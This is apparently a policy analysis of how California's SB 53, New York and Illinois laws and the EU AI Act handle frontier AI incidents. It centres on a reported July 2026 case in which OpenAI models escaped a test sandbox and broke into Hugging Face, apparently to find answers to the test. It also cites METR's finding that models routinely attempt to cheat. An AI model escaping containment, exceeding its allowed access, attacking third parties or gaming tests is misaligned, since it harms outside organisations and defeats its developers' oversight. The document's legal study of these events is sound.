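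Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. LexBlog quotes him as wanting rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

When he vetoed the bill, he also formed a group of academics to advise the state, CalMatters reported. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared in June and set out an approach called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the government checks what they publish. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around this advice on 9 July, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency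 Measure*. Until then the bill had mainly protected whistleblowers.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The main text had spent less than three months in the legislature, although Wiener had worked on the subject for much longer. An Assembly committee first limited the heavier duties to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, to spare startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million and the bill no longer required outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

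### What the Act covers

The definitions, which the California Department of Technology reprints, build on each other:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
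- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

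Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings summarises. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the Office summaries of any assessment of the risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

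A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly explains that SB 53 requires developers only to describe whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. Because the Act works by making companies disclose information, the wording that decides when they must report matters more than it would in a law that set safety standards.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment isolated from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. KQED reports that they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion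 without outside help.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released. Nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the breach the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

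### The event against the four reporting categories

The Act defines a critical safety incident through four categories, and an event has to fit only one of them.

| Category | What must have happened | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen or altered weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known theft, no known injury |
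| 2. Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| 3. Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost, but no known injury |
| 4. Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |

The third category seems intended for this kind of event, but it applies only if somebody is hurt. The first has the same limit, so a developer would have no duty under it to tell the state if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured.

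The legislature had foreseen the danger, since its findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the catastrophic risks AI may bring. The findings also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of products already on sale. But the definition itself is not limited to released models, so OpenAI could not have relied on one of its models being unreleased.

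### The fourth category, condition by condition

The fourth category requires no injury or damage. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, found each of these conditions uncertain.

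The first difficulty is that the text requires the model to deceive its developer. The models got past barriers that OpenAI had built and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But getting past a barrier is different from deceiving the person who built it, and the public accounts do not show whether the models tried to hide what they were doing. A lawyer for OpenAI could say that the models simply used every available means to solve the task. Any deception of Hugging Face's systems would not count, because Hugging Face is not the developer.

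KQED and the two lawyers disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED reports that the Act requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which overlooks the fourth category. It also reports that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. This treats any safety evaluation as excluded, but the Act excludes only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

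Their reading is better. The exclusion is clearly meant to let a company test whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, by tempting it to do so, without having to file a report each time it does. That reason does not apply when a model does something its testers never planned. OpenAI's best counterargument is that it had asked the models to break into systems, and subverting a control is a kind of breaking in. A court might accept this argument for the breach of the test environment, but probably not for the attack on another company.

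The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The event fits two of the three ways in which a catastrophic risk can arise, because the models carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, but it lacked the necessary scale. Arnold and Llerena point out that the financial harm was limited, nobody was physically hurt, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions. Someone arguing for a duty to report would answer that the category requires increased risk, not harm, and that a model breaking into a company on its own initiative demonstrates increased risk. But the Act does not specify the baseline from which the risk must have increased. It could be the developer's previous model, its last published assessment or what experts believed beforehand.

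OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have advised in good faith that the company had no duty to report, even though KQED's reason for that conclusion is probably wrong. The Act exempts such reports from the state's public records law, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley, so it is not public whether OpenAI filed one anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

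Arnold and Llerena's most important objection is that a company cannot tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown. Finding that out usually takes an investigation, which the report itself ought to start. Even a report that met every condition would contain little more than a date, a brief description and the reason the incident qualified. It would not answer most of what outside experts wanted to know in July, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

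Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap. OpenAI published a summary. A day earlier, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had described a comparable escape by an early version of its Mythos model. KQED found no other frontier developer that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

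### Wiener's defence and his earlier definition

Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, though he does not regard the work as finished. He said he had worked with the governor on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". This is a fair account of how laws get passed. After the veto, passing a modest law was better than failing again, and without SB 53 no US state would have had a duty of this kind in force in July 2026.

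It does not explain the wording of the reporting duty, because SB 1047 had better wording. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls around it. The July event fits both descriptions. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk had not demonstrably increased, since critical harm meant roughly mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But it could not have relied on the meaning of "deceptive" or on the exclusion for evaluations.

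Newsom's published reasons for the veto concerned which models the bill covered and how strictly, and reporting an incident is a small burden on a company compared with an audit. He therefore probably did not require the narrower trigger in exchange for his signature. The working group's report had shifted attention to transparency, and the 2025 drafters wrote a new definition to match. They had more time and more expert advice than the drafters of any law in the earlier sections, but they replaced a definition that fitted the first serious incident with one that probably did not.

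A careful reader could have caught this on the day of the vote just by asking what a company must report if a model gets out of control and harms nobody.

### What the 10^26 line misses

All four categories apply only to frontier models, so a model must first meet the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on how AI companies could measure their progress in order to slow it down together. In it, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Many used considerably less, and public estimates had generally been too high.

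IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes posts made the same day by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. He argued that compute no longer tracks the frontier as closely as people expected, because better algorithms account for many of the recent gains. As AI systems take over more research on algorithms, capabilities may rise faster still without larger training runs. A law that relies on the 10^26 threshold alone can therefore miss highly capable models, and McCandlish wanted regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

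*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The Act also counts this training, so the figure does not result from Anthropic leaving it out. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the line and that several versions of Opus were below it. Anthropic has not published a list of which models are above the line.

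The exceptions matter because of how the definitions combine. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a flagship model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a cheaper one, almost as capable, with 6 × 10^25. The flagship makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. But the framework, the transparency report and the duty to report incidents concern frontier models, which the cheaper model is not. If the cheaper model escaped and somebody died, the Act would encourage the company to report it but not require it to. A company that trained only the cheaper model would have no duties under these provisions.

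The count also produces odd results over time. If the company trains the cheaper model further with another 5 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies. If it instead trains a new and better model from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations, the Act does not apply. The Act does not settle whether a developer must count the compute that a larger model spent generating training data for a smaller one. Before the Act passed, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes, and proposed seven principles for closing them.

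IT之家 also reports McCandlish's claim that reliance on the threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the models involved were not legally frontier models, and the debate over the four categories was irrelevant. The claim is hard to check because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' figures. If he is right, SB 1047 would also have left the incident unregulated, since it used the same 10^26 threshold.

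### Why the drafters chose it

In 2025 most people who worried about the threshold thought it would catch too many models. The law firm Orrick wrote in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that computing advances and continued investment could push more and more models over the threshold, and presented the Act's yearly review as the remedy. The research group Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic itself expected to cross the threshold. It told the programmer Simon Willison that its model Sonnet 3.7 was below 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, March 2025).

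Even if these expectations are right about compute, they could be wrong about which models the law will cover. A compute threshold can catch a growing number of ordinary models from companies that train inefficiently while missing strong models from companies that train efficiently.

The choice was also practical, because the 2023 federal order had used the same number and companies already knew it. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) pointed out that the order also set a second threshold, at 10^23, for models trained mostly on biological data. SB 53 uses a single threshold for every kind of danger. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defended the law's limited reach, provided that the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

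The drafters knew that the number would become outdated, and Heim and Koessler had already advised regulators to update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. The Act therefore requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let an agency make them by regulation, so Romano's complaint about the rigidity of Sarbanes-Oxley fits SB 53 better than SB 1047.

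The review criteria favour keeping a compute threshold. The Department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the Act will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three, and no measure of capability does, because nobody knows a model's abilities before training it. The Department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure and six months before Kaplan's.

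Three replacements are under discussion or easy to imagine. One is a lower threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, and McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The change would be simple to enact but might not stay effective for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a threshold ten times lower would last about two years.

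Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use it to agree on common limits. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but he listed three drawbacks to basing limits on it. Using it in a statute would have at least two more obvious drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, where a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, and a developer cannot know it for certain until training is under way.

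The simplest fix would keep the threshold and extend the reporting duty to every model that a frontier developer trains. This would cover Anthropic's smaller models as long as one of its models had crossed the threshold, but it would not cover a company that had never crossed it.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted California's definition of an incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had quite different wording when the legislature passed it in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to LawAI, the institute that published Arnold and Llerena's article, that version required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Critics found "appropriate" and "unreasonable" ambiguous. The act's definition of a safety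 incident resembled the one in SB 1047 and included a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law. They did, and the two states now define a critical safety incident the same way. New York requires developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law would not have helped in July, because it does not take effect until January 2027 and a shorter deadline makes no difference when an event is not reportable.

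Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the state's emergency management agency administers in consultation with the attorney general, according to KPMG. Arnold and Llerena confirm that it too defines a critical safety incident in the same words. They also criticise some state laws for limiting how the information companies report about their internal use of AI can be shared. They argue that a state agency should be able to pass a developer's report to the federal government if the report contains evidence of a threat to national security.

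There are good arguments for uniform wording. A company that faces three definitions spends money on lawyers that it could spend on safety. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would give the three states influence over the whole country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But any fault in the shared text is repeated in every state that adopts it. New York gave up a definition that would have suited the July incident better in order to match the shared one.

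John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. It concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The record since January gives this some support. SB 53's most specific provisions, the compute threshold and the list of incidents, have fared badly. The looser duties to publish a framework and follow it have not visibly failed, but no court or regulator appears to have tested them, and a framework that a company writes for itself is hard to breach.

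### Repairs since July

SB 53's definitions appear to be unchanged as of early December 2026, but California has begun work on nearly every fault that the July incident exposed. In September, Newsom signed two bills on outside oversight. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the first standards of their kind in the country. The two bills restore something like the audits that SB 53 lost, but neither changes what a developer must report.

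On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom wanted the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. He also revived the emergency shutdown, or "kill switch", that he had rejected in SB 1047, and raised the possibility of a special legislative session. By then several similar incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had come to light.

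The recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. The regular legislative session had already ended, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Unless he calls a special session, his successor will decide what happens to the proposals.

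Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), who had studied the Act closely, reached similar conclusions in calmer terms in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. They also conclude that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, strengthen the organisations that test models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They identify three early decisions that will shape how the Act works for years: which companies it covers, how detailed the safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident reports they receive.

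Their defence depends on the reporting duty. If the Act is meant to collect evidence, a reporting trigger that misses an autonomous break-in at another company fails in a central case. Two authors have close ties to the subject, since one now works at the California office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

Adding "loss of control" to the list, as Newsom proposed, would be an improvement but could repeat the old mistake. Arnold and Llerena argue that either loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should be required, because both are hard to define and harder to prove. OpenAI could say that it never lost control because its engineers could stop the models at any time. The two lawyers would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure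 of safety or security. The July incident meets all three criteria, none of which requires knowing the models' intentions.

A trigger this broad would produce too many reports, because models often misbehave in tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a rule that required a separate filing for each attempt would make the few important reports hard to find. It could also encourage developers to test less. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report most events periodically and in aggregate, reserving fast individual reports for the most serious. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by not looking for problems, and give an agency limited power to revise the categories as experience accumulates.

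## The EU AI Act

The European Union spent three years on its AI Act, whereas California's drafters wrote the main text of SB 53 in less than three months. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in the spring of 2024. No scandal prompted it, and lawyers and computer scientists publicly criticised the drafts. If faulty wording comes from lack of time, the AI Act should contain little of it.

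The Act's timetable has also been slow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a duty to assess how some high-risk AI systems affect people's fundamental rights has been delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules on deepfakes and on general-purpose models are already in force, and both have begun to apply to real products and incidents.

### What counts as a deepfake

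Article 3(60) defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition excludes all text, and it also excludes a photorealistic image of a unicorn, because the image resembles nothing that exists.

Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system to mark synthetic output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The deployer, or professional user, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

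This provision is clearly better drafted than California's AB 2839 in one respect. A deployer whose work is evidently artistic or satirical must still disclose the deepfake, but only in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". AB 2839 required a label so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

### An ordinary phone photograph

In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) find that three of the Act's terms are hard to apply to phone camera features such as Google's Best Take. For example, a phone might take several shots of a group within a few seconds and merge a dark exposure with a bright one, so that both the faces and the window behind them are visible. If one person blinked, the software might replace her face with one from an earlier shot.

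The word "manipulated" cannot simply mean "altered", because software alters every digital photograph. A camera sensor usually records only one colour at each pixel, and the phone fills in the others, removes noise and corrects for the lens. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon and add detail that the camera could not capture. Meding and Sorge therefore consider whether the result misleads. By that test, merging exposures is harmless, but the swapped face shows a moment that never happened. If the friend had stopped smiling because the others were laughing at her expense, the picture would wrongly show her enjoying the joke.

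A provider does not have to mark output when its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", a phrase that neither the articles nor the preamble explains. Photographers have long combined pictures into panoramas, and merging exposures is just as common. But Google markets Best Take as a special feature, and unlike a panorama, it changes a person's expression. Meding and Sorge conclude that it can produce deepfakes that the exception does not cover. The exception may also come to cover face swapping once every phone does it, even though the pictures will be no more truthful.

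Another exception applies if a system does not "substantially alter" the deployer's input or its "semantics", meaning what it conveys. To test this exception, Meding and Sorge edited two copies of a photograph, adding a stylised pistol to one and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. Averaged over all the pixels, the two edits changed the data by the same amount, but only the pistol changed the picture's meaning. They read the exception as applying when *either* the data or the meaning stays much the same, which would exempt the pistol edit, and they recommend deleting the words about input data.

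Their reading is open to doubt. In ordinary English, a system that does "not alter A or B" alters neither, so the pistol would need a mark. But the phone's maker would then lose this exception for the wedding picture, because merging exposures changes nearly every pixel even though it preserves the meaning. The maker would have to rely on "standard editing" instead. Under both readings, the amount of changed data is a poor measure of deception, and a careful reader could have seen that in 2024.

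The deployer's duty has neither exception. The guest does not have to label the photo, because private users are not deployers. A hired photographer who used the same feature might have to disclose the edit even if Google did not have to mark the photo. Meding and Sorge accept that courts can settle many such cases sensibly, and no regulator is likely to pursue a wedding photographer. The uncertainty matters more to companies that make editing software, because they have to decide before release which features need marking.

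### Whether the final text answered the early critics

Criticism of the deepfake rule began with the first draft, when *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) questioned its scope. Meding and Sorge count Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius among those who objected that disclosure protects the audience of a fake rather than the person it shows. The final Act did not answer that objection, since a label on a fake nude does not protect the woman it shows. European legislators addressed the harm to her through other measures, first a 2024 directive that requires member states to criminalize publicly sharing such fakes, and then the nudification ban of 2026.

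After three years of work, the final text improves on the 2021 draft by widening who must act. The draft put the duty only on professional users, so a fake that somebody made at home would have carried no signal. The final text closes part of that gap by requiring providers to make their tools mark their output, whoever uses them. However, the new duty also brought in the terms "standard editing" and "substantially alter", and with them most of the vagueness that Meding and Sorge criticise.

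Legislators left the details to two other documents, a voluntary code of practice and Commission guidelines. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the second draft of the code, from March 2026. The draft asked providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. For deployers, it proposed one icon for content generated entirely by AI and another for existing material modified by AI. It did not say how much alteration triggers a label, and referred such questions to the guidelines. According to *Più trasparenza per fornitori sistemi IA* (Cuomo, 2026), the Commission presented its guidelines only in July 2026, about two weeks before Article 50 took effect on 2 August. The Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

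Guidelines are easier to revise than a statute, but they do not bind courts, so a company that follows them could still lose a case. Sekwenz lists beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline, and argues that two categories, real and fake, are too few to sort them.

She also gives some indication of how often platforms use labels. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must file a statement of reasons when they restrict a post. By late April 2026 they had filed about 153 million statements in the category "synthetic media". About 130 million of these recorded a removal, and only 1.4 million recorded a label. These figures count statements, not separate posts, and a platform may label many pictures without filing a statement. They still suggest that, before the new labelling duties began, platforms usually removed the synthetic media they acted against.

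### A chapter added after ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as grading exams or screening job applicants, which poorly suited general-purpose models. Member governments had started to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made it urgent. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version of the bill in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for them that December. The part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI therefore took shape in about one of the three years spent on the law.

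The Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data in that total, a question SB 53 leaves open. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

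Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical and biological weapons among the risks covered. The Act does not define an AI agent, but the Commission considers the Act's definitions of a system and a model broad enough for the rules to apply to agents.

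The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can also change the threshold by *delegated act*, a regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The 2021 draft would have let the Commission amend the list of techniques that defined AI. The final text fixes that definition and leaves the threshold adjustable, which is sensible because companies need a stable idea of what the law covers.

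| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25, as a presumption |
| Synthetic training data | Unclear whether it counts | Counts, according to the preamble |
| A strong model below the threshold | Not covered | The Commission can designate it |
| Who can change the threshold | The legislature | The Commission, subject to objection |
| Models not yet released | Covered | Disputed |

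Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that the presumption catches by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Such counts rest largely on outsiders' guesses about training compute, and Kaplan has since disclosed that the guesses for Anthropic's models were generally too high. A lower count would not be reassuring if it meant that strong models were falling below the threshold.

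The Commission has reason to raise the threshold as more ordinary models pass 10^25, and to lower it as algorithms improve. Designation lets officials deal with a single model without deciding whether to move the threshold, but only if they know the model is strong, and for that they depend heavily on the companies. Three civil society groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

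### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Just over two weeks earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. By 2 August, Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

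The incident fits the European reporting duty better than California's. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, injuries, serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories undertake to report within five days. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. It also reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time that August, to demand information from leading developers on security, safety and copyright.

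The requests went to more than 30 companies, and in October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

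On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to a report relayed by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

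Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A Commission implementing regulation governs how officials start and end such proceedings, and how a provider must give evaluators access to its model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of Article 50.

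### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Both companies' models were being tested when they attacked outsiders. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also said its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

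An unnamed Commission official suggested a compromise to Euronews, in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews noted that the Hugging Face breach had affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's text. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially. It puts a system into service by supplying it for use, or by using it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks into someone's servers has done damage there, but nobody has supplied it to the servers' owner. According to the European Commission's summary of its scope, the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release.

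The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI's test fits that category badly. The Act defines such testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data about the system's intended use. OpenAI had tried to keep its test isolated from the internet, although the model attacked a live company.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only the time before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time of the breach, the exemption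 would not protect OpenAI's handling of it, though it might still cover the unreleased model that took part.

A company that uses an unreleased model inside its own business, for example to write its software, has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that is only testing the model. Using it this way arguably puts the model into service, at least if the use is in the EU. The exemption could therefore depend on which of the company's offices use the model, which would be an odd way to decide whether its developer must assess the risk of an escape.

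OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue from timing. Both disclosed the breaches before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began, and a court might not let it punish earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on what the companies have done since. Its November questions about changes in safety practice would suit that approach.

Scannell's reading is therefore stronger for an unreleased model that only its developer had used before it escaped. The drafters borrowed the structure of European product safety law, which assumes that a product becomes dangerous to outsiders when somebody supplies it. That assumption fails for an agent that can reach the internet during a test, though it was reasonable for a toy or a lift and spared university researchers paperwork. SB 53 has a flawed list of incidents, but it applies to a developer from the start of training.

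Adding a sentence to Article 2(8) could end the exemption whenever a model under test gains access to systems outside its developer's control. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act but not the scope of the law, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. They had adopted amendments in the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

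## US frontier AI bills after the July 2026 incident

Members of Congress were already drafting rules for frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By early December, Congress had three leading bills and several rival drafts but had passed none of them. Comparing earlier and later drafts helps separate what the incident changed from what legislators had already decided.

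### What Congress had written before July

The political shift began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months, but the announcement changed what they said and did.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. President Trump had signed an order on voluntary reviews of AI models days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long and also covered subjects such as mass layoffs caused by AI.

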